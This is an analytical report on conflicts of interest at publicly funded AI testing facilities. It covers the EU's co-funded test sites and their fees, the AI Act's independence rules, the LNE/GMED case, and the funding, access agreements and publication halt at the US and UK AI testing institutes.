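# Conflicts of interest when public bodies co-fund and profit from AI testing facilities

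## How a public body comes to gain from testing AI

An AI testing facility is a laboratory, institute, track or range where people try out an AI system and measure how it behaves. Governments fund many of these facilities, alone or with the companies whose systems are tested there. Public funding makes sense because the public bears much of the harm when an unsafe system reaches a hospital or a road. But a public body that tests AI can also gain from the companies it tests. It may earn fees from them, need their consent to see their systems, or have a duty to help their industry grow, and some proposals would make the state a shareholder. Such ties could make safety assessments worse, or make sound ones harder to believe.

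Charité's *Concept of Testing and Experimentation Facilities* sets out the terms for the European Union's co-funded test sites. Large firms pay from a price list, small firms pay nothing while the funded project lasts, and each site must have a business plan for the time after. Suppose a hospital runs such a site for medical AI, and the public money is about to end. Its best customer sends in a program that looks for strokes on brain scans, and in the tests the program misses one stroke in five among patients over eighty. The staff must report this to a company whose next order would pay two of their salaries, and which will fill in an evaluation form when the job ends. Even without a bribe or a complaint from the company, the site has a reason to put the results for patients over eighty in an appendix, and a laboratory funded only by taxes would not have that particular reason.

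### Conflict, bias, corruption and capture

A tester has a conflict of interest when its duty to report truthfully competes with something it stands to gain or lose. This follows the definition that a US Institute of Medicine committee adopted in a 2009 National Academies report: circumstances in which a secondary interest might unduly influence someone's professional judgment about a primary one. For a testing facility, the primary interest is a true report. Money is the obvious secondary interest, but the committee's list, which Columbia University's *Conflict of Interest* quotes, also includes professional advancement, recognition and favours to colleagues. These other interests matter for public bodies because officials rarely keep the fees themselves, but they do stand to gain a bigger institute, a safer budget or a later job.

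A conflict of interest exists whether or not anyone acts on it, as the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Conflict of interest* makes explicit. Bias is a skew in the results. A tester with a conflict can report accurately, and a tester without one can produce biased results, for instance because the test questions had leaked into the system's training data. Corruption is knowingly exchanging a favourable report for a favour. Capture is the steady shift of a public body's decisions towards the regulated industry's interest and away from the public's. People often confuse these, as Carpenter and Moss (2014) point out in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. At the hospital site, the conflict exists from the day the customer signs. Leaving the over-eighties out of the summary would be bias, and taking money to leave them out would be corruption. It would be capture if pressure from companies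 had gradually changed the site's whole way of scoring over the years.

Auditors also distinguish independence in fact from independence in appearance. A tester is independent in fact if it would have written the same report with funding from elsewhere. It is independent in appearance if an informed outsider would have good reason to believe this. A scrupulous laboratory with a single client may well be independent in fact but will struggle to appear so. A laboratory with impeccable funding can also appear independent when it is not, for example because its director privately hopes for a job at the company being tested. Lost credibility is a separate harm, because even an accurate report does little for safety if its readers don't believe it.

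Conflict-of-interest rules mostly judge appearances, because outsiders can't tell whether money has actually biased an auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies, treats a client's revenue as material when people could reasonably see it as a threat to the auditor's independence. In other fields, the threshold is typically 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's annual fees. Testers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, would find it hard to stay below that threshold because so few companies build these systems. A tester whose only clients are six developers must get at least a sixth of its fees, about 17 per cent, from one of them.

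### Five ties

Five ties can give a public tester something to lose from an unwelcome result:

- Fees from the tested: the company pays for its own test, and the tester's income falls if the company stops coming.
- Co-funding: public bodies and companies pay for one facility together, in cash, computing power, staff or access, and the companies can withdraw their part.
- Access dependence: the tester sees the system only if the company consents.
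- Ownership of shares: the state's holding may lose value when a bad result becomes public.
- A growth mandate: the body has an official duty to promote the industry, so a fail counts against one half of its job.

Access dependence is the easiest of these to overlook, because it can arise without any payment. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a prominent law school that, despite having AI governance experts on its staff, nearly signed a licence forbidding any "test or review" of a new AI platform. Last-minute negotiation removed the clause, which suggests that a customer with some standing can push back, but a safety tester is usually not a customer. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, most outside evaluators of frontier systems at the end of 2025 had the same access as ordinary users, and those with more relied on the companies' goodwill.

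Some governments still rely on companies' goodwill. On 29 September 2026, the US President and the heads of six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord under which each company is to set up four layers of controls and audits. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the accord is voluntary and does not require anyone to publish the audit results.

### When leniency pays

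The pull of fees is simple enough to write down. Let p be the rise in the chance that a client leaves if the tester fails its system, and V the value to the tester of that client's future fees. Let q be the chance that somebody discovers a lenient report, and L what the tester then loses. Leniency pays when

p × V > q × L

In an invented example, the hospital site expects €1.2 million from its best customer over the next three years. A fail would raise the chance that the customer leaves from 10 to 40 per cent, so it would cost the site an expected €360,000 (30 per cent of €1.2 million). A lenient report has a 5 per cent chance of being exposed by a later accident or a rival laboratory, and exposure would cost the site €6 million in other contracts and grants, an expected loss of €300,000. The site is therefore €60,000 better off, on average, if it is lenient. The two expected losses would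 be equal if the chance of exposure were 6 per cent, and above that an honest report would cost the site less.

Strictly, V should be the fee minus the costs the tester would avoid by not doing the work. A test track or computing cluster has to be maintained whether or not it has clients, so for these facilities V is most of the fee. Facilities with high fixed costs are therefore more exposed to conflicts of interest than their modest profits suggest.

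The reasoning comes from the theory of financial auditing, particularly DeAngelo's *Auditor size and audit quality* (1981) and a companion paper of the same year. Simunic and Stein (1986) lay out the steps in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*. An auditor learns a client's business in the first year, so later audits cost less. Rival auditors know this and bid the first year's fee down below cost. The winner recovers the loss through later fees that exceed its costs, but only if the client stays, which gives the client bargaining power. However, the auditor's other clients may leave if they learn that it cheated. DeAngelo called their business a "collateral bond". A large auditor has more of this business to lose, so it should be more independent than a small one.

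Simunic and Stein disputed part of this argument. They objected that nobody had shown empirically that auditors' costs fall much with experience, and that the argument follows rather mechanically from that assumption. The objection does not undermine the inequality, which requires only that future fees exceed the cost of the work, for whatever reason. The bond is the weaker part of the theory when applied to AI, because it depends on a tester having many clients, and a specialist in frontier systems has only a handful.

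DeAngelo defined audit quality as the probability, as the market judges it, that an auditor will both discover a breach and report it. A tester can be lenient at either stage. One who finds a flaw and hides it leaves a record that somebody may find later. One who never tests the over-eighties leaves almost no record and can plausibly blame the budget, so q is smaller for omissions than for lies. If anything, revenue dependence should show up more in the choice of tests than in false results.

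A fixed price does not remove the problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that payment should not depend on the result, but an auditor may still believe that future work or continued access depends on a favourable finding. The inequality also covers access if V is the value of being able to test the company's next system. V can then be large even for a public institute that charges nothing.

Now let a public authority assign the tester, so that the client cannot choose. All four terms change:

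| Term | When the client chooses | When an authority assigns the tester |
|---|---|---|
| p, rise in the chance of leaving | High if a softer tester is available | Near zero, unless the company can refuse testing or lobby for another tester |
| V, value of future fees | Depends on keeping the client | Continues whatever the result; zero if a levy on the whole industry pays |
| q, chance of discovery | Rival testers may expose a soft report | Lower if there is only one tester; higher if the authority repeats some tests |
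| L, loss on discovery | Other clients leave | Other clients cannot leave either; budgets, careers and legal liability remain |

Using invented numbers again, p might fall to 0.02, making the left side €24,000. If q drops to 3 per cent because no rival is looking, and L drops to €1 million because the other clients cannot leave, the right side is €30,000. Leniency is then no longer profitable, though only narrowly, and the tester has also lost most of its reason to be careful. Assignment works better when somebody checks the work, as happened in an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. It also constrains a whole industry less than it constrains one company. A drug maker cannot take its medicine to a rival of the US regulator, but drug makers together can bargain over the fees that help fund the regulator.

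### What a claim of capture has to show

An incentive to be lenient does not by itself amount to capture, which critics allege far more often than they demonstrate. For Carpenter and Moss, capture occurs when an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone alleging capture should therefore state what the public interest is, in a form that evidence or argument could overturn, and show that decisions shifted away from it and towards the industry. They should also show that the industry deliberately worked for the shift, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. For a testing facility, this might mean a published pass mark, a series of decisions that lowered it or stopped applying it, and a record of companies pressing for those decisions.

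Evidence of motive alone does not meet the standard for showing capture. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president against seeking the repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission. He wrote that the commission would increasingly take the railroads' view as it grew older. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture. Carpenter and Moss reply that it shows only what one man with a stake in the outcome expected, not what the commission went on to do. They are nearly as strict about the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once regulated US airlines. It is perhaps the best American candidate for a full demonstration of capture, but they still find proof of the industry's role elusive.

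This high bar for proving capture will miss some real cases, as those who set it concede. It also leaves out the mechanism in the inequality, in which a tester softens a report for fear of losing a client. If the client never asked for this, the tester has still served the public badly, but it does not count as capture because no company has acted. Failure to prove capture therefore does not show that fees had no effect on the results.

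Carpenter and Moss call capture weak if the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, and strong if the public would be better off scrapping the regulation or replacing it entirely. They add that capture can be "corrosive", making rules less strict or enforcement weaker, whereas older theories had looked mainly for rules that shut out competitors. More lenient thresholds and missing tests would be corrosive in this sense. If the hospital site still catches most dangerous programs, closing it because it is somewhat lenient with its best customer would probably be a mistake.

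### The case for partnership

A tester funded only by public money can be under-resourced, slow and ignorant of the technology. Ho and colleagues treat resources, along with independence, as a central problem of AI evaluation. They report that a bipartisan commission recommended letting US federal agencies set aside a small share of programme budgets for evaluation, but Congress left that out of the 2018 Evidence Act and told agencies to use existing procedures. The Treasury, with more than 100,000 staff, has fewer than five full-time employees dedicated to evaluation. The Department of Homeland Security reported 26 uses of AI that affect people's rights in 2024, and its 2025 evaluation plan mentions none of them. These agencies were evaluating their own programmes rather than testing companies' products, but the figures show how easily agencies neglect evaluation when nobody reserves money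 for it.

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) compares evaluations that governments build alone with ones they build with contractors, fund through grants or leave to the companies. Private firms hold much of the expertise and data needed for testing, while public agencies are cautious with taxpayers' money and slow to build up specialist staff. To find out whether a chatbot could help a novice engineer a dangerous pathogen, a tester may need biologists, people skilled at getting round a model's safeguards, and classified data. Government is well placed to supply the classified data but little else. In the paper's comparison, evaluations that a government builds alone score well on independence and security, but they cost a lot and do nothing to develop a wider field of evaluators. It is also arguably fairer for the companies to bear most of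 the cost of testing advanced AI, since they stand to gain most from it.

Many experts in frontier AI hold shares in the companies that build it, and *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that excluding them all could leave too few qualified auditors. As a compromise, it proposes that lead auditors should hold no direct stake in the company under audit, while everyone else on the team should disclose theirs. A government that owned shares in a developer and led the audit itself would break that rule.

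The argument for partnership is a strong case for using the industry's money and knowledge, but it does not justify letting each company pick its tester or decide after a bad result whether to use that tester again. A levy can raise the money without giving any one company that choice. The knowledge is harder to obtain without a company's cooperation, because a levy does not supply engineers who know how a particular model was trained. To examine a system before its release, a government also needs either the developer's consent or a law that compels access.

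## The European Union's co-funded AI testing facilities

The terms of the invented hospital site came from four real networks of test sites, the Testing and Experimentation Facilities (TEFs), which the European Union and its member states co-fund. The Fondazione Bruno Kessler (FBK), a research foundation in Trento, coordinates agrifoodTEF, which covers farming and food. Charité, Berlin's university hospital, coordinates TEF-Health. The French research institute CEA-List runs AI-MATTERS, for manufacturing, and the Technical University of Denmark leads CitCom.ai, which tests AI for power, transport and other city services. Each network has sites in several countries. TEF-Health has 52 partners across nine countries, and these partners include hospitals, universities and research laboratories. A company that wants a test signs a contract with one of these partners.

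The TEFs take products that already work in the laboratory and test them on a farm, in a mock operating theatre or on a factory line. A product must be at technology readiness level 6 to 8 on a nine-point scale that runs from a basic idea to a system in everyday use. By that stage a company has usually spent most of its development money, so a bad result is costly.

### Where the money comes from

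FBK's press release for the June 2023 launch, *Europe launches massive AI test facilities*, reports total funding of €220 million from the European Commission, more than half of the member states and 128 partners. Half of each network's budget comes from the Digital Europe Programme, the EU's fund for digital technology. The European Commission lists other EU funds, national and regional money, and the partners' own resources as sources for the other half. According to Charité, the EU planned to give €30 million each to the farming, health and manufacturing networks and €20 million to the one for cities, a total of €110 million. A single site could expect about €5 million from the EU over the whole project and the same amount from its own country. TEF-Health's project runs for five years from January 2023.

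Governments were to supply most of the national half, but the terms also allow private co-funders, such as investors, if they commit the money before the consortium applies. The grant can pay for staff, software and robots but not for buildings. A hospital or institute therefore provides its own premises, and their upkeep remains a fixed cost after the project ends.

The Commission also wants to test generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images. The European Commission's (2026) work programme for 2025 to 2027 provides for upgrading existing facilities to validate generative AI applications, and a new network should follow. *Testing GenAI4EU applications at scale and under real-world conditions*, the consultancy Tiko Pro's summary of the planned call, gives the network a budget of €10 million, half of it from the EU, and a deadline for bids in the second quarter of 2027. The summary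 lists AI developers among the groups that the consortium should represent. If the final call keeps this, some of the companies that build generative AI would help to run the network that tests it.

### How a company buys a test

A small company applies by registering on the TEF-Health platform, describing its product and declaring that it meets the conditions for a discount, which include European ownership and a readiness level of at least 6. Expert evaluators then score the application, a step that should take about 45 working days. TEF-Health sets no pass mark, so the partners see the scores and choose which applicants to talk to. An interested partner sends a quotation, the two sides negotiate and sign a contract, and the partner carries out the work and reports to the company. Both then fill in an evaluation form, and the company receives a statement of how much public aid its discount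 was worth.

The scoring favours products with commercial prospects. Of 100 points, 25 depend on whether the network's services suit the applicant and 20 on whether those services can raise the product's readiness level. Novelty, sound technology and a credible budget count for 15 each, and unmet medical need for 10. A product earns no additional points if its failure could do a lot of harm, although a programme designed mainly for public safety would presumably test such products first.

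The contract falls under private law, and the two sides agree its terms. TEF-Health's call for applicants does not require anyone to publish the result or send it to a regulator. At the hypothetical hospital site, the company would receive the finding about patients over eighty, and anyone else would learn of it only if the contract or the company allowed it.

### Prices, discounts and the end of the grant

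TEF-Health's *Unlocking Health* (2026), a brochure from the Belgian partners, sets out full and reduced prices side by side. Four of its services show the range:

| Service | Provider | Full price | Reduced price for small firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model performance evaluation | Multitel, a research centre | €1,000–1,300 a day | €700–1,000 a day |
| AI model testing and validation | CETIC, a research centre | €1,144 a day | €858 a day |
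| Clinical validation | HUmani, a hospital network | €63–265 an hour | €48–202 an hour |
| AI evaluation | VITO, a research institute | €175 an hour | €0–100 an hour |

CETIC's discount is 25 per cent, whereas Charité describes the service as free for small firms. Other partners are more generous than CETIC. The Czech research centre CEITEC, for example, advertises a 100 per cent discount for small firms through AI-MATTERS. Some sites have therefore already begun to depend on revenue from clients, even small ones, but the sums are modest. LNE, the French national laboratory for measurement and testing, charges €6,000 to €12,000 under the TEF-Health call for evaluating an AI system's performance on test data, and half as much for checking its robustness. At such prices, one small firm has little influence over a national laboratory, but a large firm that pays full price and returns with every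 new version has more.

The discounts follow from the EU's State aid rules, which restrict the use of public money to favour particular companies. The TEFs treat the difference between the list price of a service and the price paid as aid to the client. A small firm that buys ten days of testing from CETIC pays €8,580 instead of €11,440, so it receives €2,860 in aid. Under the "de minimis" regulation, which exempts small amounts of aid from the usual controls, TEF-Health can give one company discounts worth up to €300,000 over three years.

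Charité's terms require the facilities to pass on all the State aid they receive to clients as discounts. A facility can't do that without clients, so it still has to attract them even during the funded years. The public money does make it less dependent on any particular client, because another small firm can take the discount instead.

That protection and the discounts end with the grant, which for TEF-Health is on 31 December 2027. Business plans for later years may include profit, which the facility should ideally reinvest. The Commission welcomed letters from likely customers as evidence of demand. If CETIC's prices stay as they are, a day that costs a small firm €858 will cost it €1,144, a third more. Some small firms will stop coming, and the site will rely more on companies that can afford the full price.

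At a 2021 workshop on the manufacturing network, the European Commission asked participants what would attract larger firms. The answers included expertise, newer equipment, lower costs than running one's own test site, and "the ability to adjust the TEF to their needs". A site can reasonably adjust a test to a factory's layout but not adjust the pass mark, and a site that depends on repeat business will sometimes have to tell a good customer that it is asking for the second. Public test ranges for drones and automated vehicles face the same difficulty, because they also have to find customers.

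Outsiders cannot easily tell how far this dependence has gone. The European Commission's main page on the TEFs, last updated in September 2026, gives budgets but not the number of tests sold or the income from fees. The coordinator of AI-MATTERS put its offer at about 290 services in a joint press release distributed by the Danish news agency Ritzau, but that figure does not show how many were sold. The platform that Charité runs for TEF-Health compiles regular digests of completed services for the Commission and the national funders. If the Commission and the funders published each site's fee income and the share that came from its largest client, outsiders could apply the 10 or 15 per cent threshold usual for auditors.

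### Help for developers or a safeguard for the public

The Commission's stated aim is to help developers bring trustworthy AI to market more efficiently and to encourage its use in Europe. The launch release went further, describing the TEFs as "filters and safeguards between technology providers and society", comparing them with Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme for cars, and promising "testing and approval as a service".

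A report from a Testing and Experimentation Facility (TEF) is not a legal approval, and under Charité's terms the facilities do not replace certification bodies. No company has to use a TEF before selling its product, and one that dislikes its report can usually set it aside. TEFs also differ from Euro NCAP, which publishes star ratings that any car buyer can look up, whereas a TEF partner reports to its client. Makers of dangerous products can therefore avoid TEF testing, and they have the strongest reason to do so.

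A test site's report can influence decisions even if it has no legal force. A company may show it to a hospital considering the product, to an investor, or to the body that will certify the product. As a paid adviser, the site may properly keep its client's secrets and want the client to succeed. This creates a conflict of interest once outsiders rely on the report as evidence of safety, because the site then has a duty to them as well. These outsiders neither choose nor pay the site, and they see only the reports that the client decides to show them.

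### The separation that the AI Act requires

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, gives the formal check to other organisations. Developers of some high-risk systems (those that could seriously harm people's health, safety or rights) need an assessment by a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to check products against EU law. The European Commission's *Article 31* requires a notified body to be independent of the company whose system it assesses, that company's competitors, and any other operator with an economic interest in the system. The body, its top managers and its assessors may not be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI. They must also avoid any other activity, particularly consultancy, that could conflict with their independence in the assessments the body is designated to carry out.

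Much of what TEF partners sell is consultancy, including regulatory strategy, gap analysis and help improving the model. They are allowed to sell it because they are not acting as notified bodies. To become one, a partner would have to stop advising on the kind of system it assessed, or move either the advice or the assessments to another organisation.

Article 31 contains no rule about fees. A notified body can meet the article's definition of independence and still depend for its income on manufacturers who choose it and may choose another body next time. The law addresses conflicts from advising manufacturers more thoroughly than conflicts from relying on them for revenue.

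Two other parts of the Act bring testers closer to public authorities. Article 57 provides for regulatory sandboxes, where a company tests a system under a plan agreed with a national authority, and the TEFs can supply the equipment and expertise. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, gives member states until 2 August 2027 to have at least one sandbox running. Because a public authority supervises the trial, the developer has less control over who learns of a bad result than under a private contract. However, Article 57 also lists faster market access among the sandboxes' aims, so the supervising authority has a mandate to promote growth too.

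The Act provides a different kind of tester for enforcement. The European Commission's *Article 84* requires the Commission to designate one or more "Union AI testing support structures". Mishcon de Reya's *Article 84 Union AI Testing Support Structures* gives the fuller text, which also requires these structures to provide independent technical or scientific advice when the Commission, the board of member states or a market surveillance authority asks for it. They serve the enforcer, who loses nothing when a product fails. The European Commission (2024) set up a separate pilot action for such facilities instead of giving the job to the TEFs. That seems the right decision, since a laboratory that recently advised a developer is badly placed to investigate it for a regulator.

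### LNE, its subsidiary and a lung-cancer program

How well the partners keep advice separate from certification depends on how they are organised. LNE, which the French state partly owns, is a good test case. It coordinates the French partners in three of the four TEFs, and its subsidised services include testing, regulatory assistance and several kinds of certification. agrifoodTEF's *Certification of AI processes by LNE* describes one certification, which covers how a company designs, develops, evaluates and maintains its AI. LNE reviews the documents and carries out an audit, a committee reads the file, and LNE decides whether to grant the certificate. Follow-up audits take place after 12 and 24 months, and renewal after three years.

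This certificate is voluntary and does not replace the assessment under the AI Act, so Article 31 does not govern it. But the catalogue says it "will convince the relevant authorities". LNE therefore offers developers both help with regulation and a certificate meant to convince regulators, through the same programme and partly at public expense.

GMED, a notified body for medical devices, carries out mandatory checks. LNE's *CE marking of Medical Devices (MD) and In Vitro Diagnostic Medical Devices* identifies it as LNE's subsidiary. The Digital Omnibus lets existing notified bodies for medical devices and other products, such as GMED, assess AI under the AI Act if their original designation included a check against four paragraphs of Article 31, including the two on independence and consultancy. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Paragraph 6, which requires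 documented procedures to safeguard impartiality throughout the organisation, is not one of the four, though product laws may impose a similar requirement.

The French company Median Technologies has dealt with both LNE and GMED over the same product, eyonis LCS, a program that finds nodules on lung scans and estimates how likely they are to be cancer. *Nos clients témoignent*, an LNE client testimonial from April 2026, describes two jobs LNE did for Median through TEF-Health. In the first, LNE examined documents on how Median designed, developed and evaluated its AI, spent a day with the teams, and wrote a report on how mature the processes were. In the second, it drew up an evaluation plan for each of the program's four functions and measured two of the most critical ones. LNE found its results similar to Median's own and concluded that the system met the quality goals Median had set.

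The remaining steps took about a year. An LNE project manager presented the Median case to other small firms at a webinar on 13 June 2025, according to EBRAINS's *Service Provider’s Pitches #1* (2025), which describes LNE's evaluations as "independent, unbiased". On 1 July, Median Technologies (2025) announced that it had applied for the CE marking, which shows that a product meets EU requirements. Median Technologies (2026) reported that GMED certified its quality management system in March 2026. GMED had also granted the program the CE marking by early July, according to HLTH's *Median Technologies’ eyonis® LCS Receives CE Marking Following FDA Clearance* (2026).

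None of this is evidence that LNE's work swayed GMED or that the program is unsafe. The US Food and Drug Administration, which belongs to neither group, cleared the program in February 2026. But there is an appearance of conflict, because LNE had sold Median a favourable evaluation that a harsh verdict from GMED would have contradicted. Median expected the evaluation to make its dealings with notified bodies easier. It also said that it wanted to keep working with LNE, and praised LNE's staff for doing more than the contract required to support their clients. The evaluation result and Median's comments come from a brochure that LNE published to win business, which was unlikely to feature a client whose product had done badly.

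The AI Act's wording seems to permit such an arrangement. Article 31 applies to the notified body, its top managers and the staff who carry out assessments, but does not mention a parent company that advises the same client. Medical-device law has separate independence rules, which may also cover a notified body's owners. France's medicines agency, ANSM, designates the country's notified bodies for medical devices and monitors them continuously together with a European team. It charges nothing for assessing and designating them, so it would not lose fees by being strict with GMED.

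GMED was the only French notified body under the EU's medical-device regulation until ANSM designated a second in April 2024. Before then, a French manufacturer that LNE had advised could avoid GMED only by going to a notified body abroad. Now that France has an alternative, a rule that a certifier outside the group should assess any product LNE has advised on or tested for the developer would remove most of the doubt. It would also cause some delay and lose some shared expertise. The separation of testing from regulation was also at issue in British construction before the Grenfell Tower fire.

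### What the defence depends on

The case for the TEFs starts with the fact that they advise companies and do not certify products. An adviser who finds a flaw before launch gives the company a chance to fix it, and companies are more likely to seek advice that stays private. Median has said that if it knows early that its data are biased, it can correct them before the bias affects the algorithm. Many small firms lack both the patients and the equipment to test properly on their own. The facilities must provide relevant data where testing requires them, and a hospital's own scans are a harder test than scans the developer has picked. If a facility's report is too lenient, a notified body may still examine the product.

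This last argument works only where a notified body is involved, and often none is. The Digital Omnibus confirms that, among the sensitive uses the Act lists as high-risk, only biometric systems currently require one. Manufacturers of some regulated products can also assess their own compliance if they follow harmonised standards, which are technical standards that the EU recognises as proof of compliance. An AI system that helps to run a town's electricity supply could well go into use with no outside examination except CitCom.ai's. The TEF's work would then matter most for public safety where nobody is responsible for checking it. Where a notified body is involved, the safeguard depends on the body repeating some of the tests rather than just filing the TEF's report.

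Defenders also stress that the sites are open to all. Charité's terms require open, transparent and non-discriminatory access for technology providers in the member states and associated countries, whether or not their own government helps to pay. This guards against a site serving a national champion and refusing its rivals. In practice, however, only small firms get the discounts, and the partners select applicants according to their capacity. Open access also does not prevent leniency, because a site can be equally lenient with every client.

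For the moment the conflict is fairly mild, because public money still covers much of the cost, most clients are probably small, and the test reports are not binding. The timetable is likely to make it worse. Median went to LNE because it expected the duties for high-risk AI to apply from 2026, but the Digital Omnibus has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The delay reduces demand while the subsidies last and moves much of it to the period after they end. The notified bodies' association, Team-NB (2025), raised a similar concern even before the postponement, warning that frequent changes and extensions to the rules were raising the cost of assessments and threatening its members' sustainability. TEF-Health's grant ends seven months before the duties for medical devices begin, so its sites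 may have to rely during those months on fees from companies that are not yet obliged to prepare.

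## Government AI testing institutes in the United States and Britain

The American and British governments each run an institute that tests advanced AI models without charging developers. Because neither institute relies on fees, neither will face the choice that TEF-Health's sites will face when their grant ends. But both depend on developers, who decide whether to give them access to a model before its release, and on politicians, who decide their funding and leadership. In the United States, politicians also decide whether anyone outside government can read the institute's findings.

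Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) traces the American institute to an executive order that President Biden signed in 2023. It began as the AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. President Trump's Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the department called "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" in the title of its *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The British institute also started as an AI Safety Institute and has been the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) since February 2025.

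### Access by agreement

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first American agreements in 2024, giving the institute access to their major new models before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing and left out other leading developers. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026, as NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced. The centre also renegotiated the older agreements to match Lutnick's directions and the administration's AI Action Plan. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

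The agreements give the centre far deeper access than most outside evaluators have, and it obtained this access without a law. Developers frequently hand over versions of a model with the safeguards weakened or removed, which testers need in order to measure what the model could do for someone who got past its refusals. Staff from other agencies can take part through a taskforce called TRAINS, and some tests can run in classified settings.

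However, no law requires the companies to continue. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that nobody at the developers or elsewhere in the federal government has a legal duty to listen to the centre. If one of the five companies withdrew, the centre would lose access to that company's unreleased models, which it could not get from anyone else. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, compares the centre with the federal highway safety agency, which crashes cars into walls and shares the data with the public. That agency can get its cars from a dealer, so it does not depend on the manufacturers' goodwill.

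A developer can influence testers without threatening to leave, because they know that it can. If this dependence on access affects their work, the effect should appear first in what they publish. In November 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It has also published critical findings on models from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer. Anyone can download and run these open-weight models, so CAISI did not need the developers' consent and had no partnership to lose.

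This pattern has other explanations. The AI Action Plan told the centre to evaluate Chinese models and, where appropriate, to publish the results. In late 2024 the American and British institutes published joint pre-release tests of one Anthropic and one OpenAI model, so partnering with a company did not rule out publishing results about its models. Still, most of the 40 evaluations have stayed private, and Americans can more easily find the centre's criticism of Chinese models than of the models most of them use.

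The centre also has a growth mandate. Lutnick designated it industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing, joint research and best practice on commercial AI. An office that companies approach for help has a reason to stay on good terms with them. The mandate did not end the centre's safety testing, although Axios had reported an expected shift from safety towards acceleration.

Some partners also help design the tests. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes joint work on frameworks, datasets and procedures for finding unexpected behaviour and ways AI systems could be misused. Microsoft has run AI systems for many customers and knows things about their failures that a small public office could not learn alone. But a developer that helps build a test also learns what the test leaves out, and could train a model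 on similar questions. The centre can limit this risk by developing methods with companies but writing the questions itself.

### Money, directors and the halt in publishing

ABC News puts the centre's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. Congress appropriated "up to" $10 million for 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In June a House committee unanimously approved a bill that would write the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, thought this was too little and offered an amendment proposing $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure.

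OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A simple theory of industry capture would not predict that a company would lobby for a better-funded examiner, and money from Congress does not depend on any one test result. OpenAI may also have had its own reasons. Obernolte's separate draft framework would combine a permanent federal centre with the pre-emption of many state AI laws, a combination that a developer could find attractive. Other proposals would have the industry pay for testing, for example through a watchdog modelled on FINRA, which supervises American stockbrokers.

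The centre lost two directors in four months. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Transformer reports that observers attributed his removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has been acting head since. The Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) asked Lutnick to justify both departures, citing reports that the White House had forced Fall out as well.

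Burns's appointment raised a conflict of interest, because he would have supervised tests of models made by Anthropic, his former employer. The usual remedy is for the director to stand aside from those tests and sell any shares. A ban on people from the industry would also have excluded the centre's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work on OpenAI's models. If officials removed Burns because they disliked Anthropic, they eliminated a possible source of bias in the company's favour but signalled to staff that the White House would welcome bias against it.

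In June, administration officials told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while they implemented a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the White House's National Cyber Director. Officials were worried that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. That is a reasonable ground for withholding details that might help an attacker, such as exactly which flaws a model can exploit, but a weaker one for withholding every report.

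The halt was also incomplete, since in July the two governments released UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers a newer Moonshot model. Khanna quotes its finding that the model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations. He also cites reports that the centre no longer publishes its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the AI Action Plan called for publishing them. By November, ABC News was reporting that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

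The halt looks more like dependence on politicians than on companies. OpenAI had called for a stronger centre the week before news of the halt broke, and the Journal's account describes a struggle inside the administration over who reviews models. Republican Senator Ted Budd also objected, arguing in his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026) that open findings help other researchers and warn American businesses about unsafe Chinese models. The published accounts offer no evidence that industry pushed for the halt, so it does not meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture.

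The White House has since become more closely involved with the centre. Two former officials told ABC News that the centre's staff were asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three senior officials would move there and answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser. Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre six months earlier. Under this arrangement, one of the people who ordered the halt would supervise some of the staff whose reports it covers.

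### Executive Order 14409

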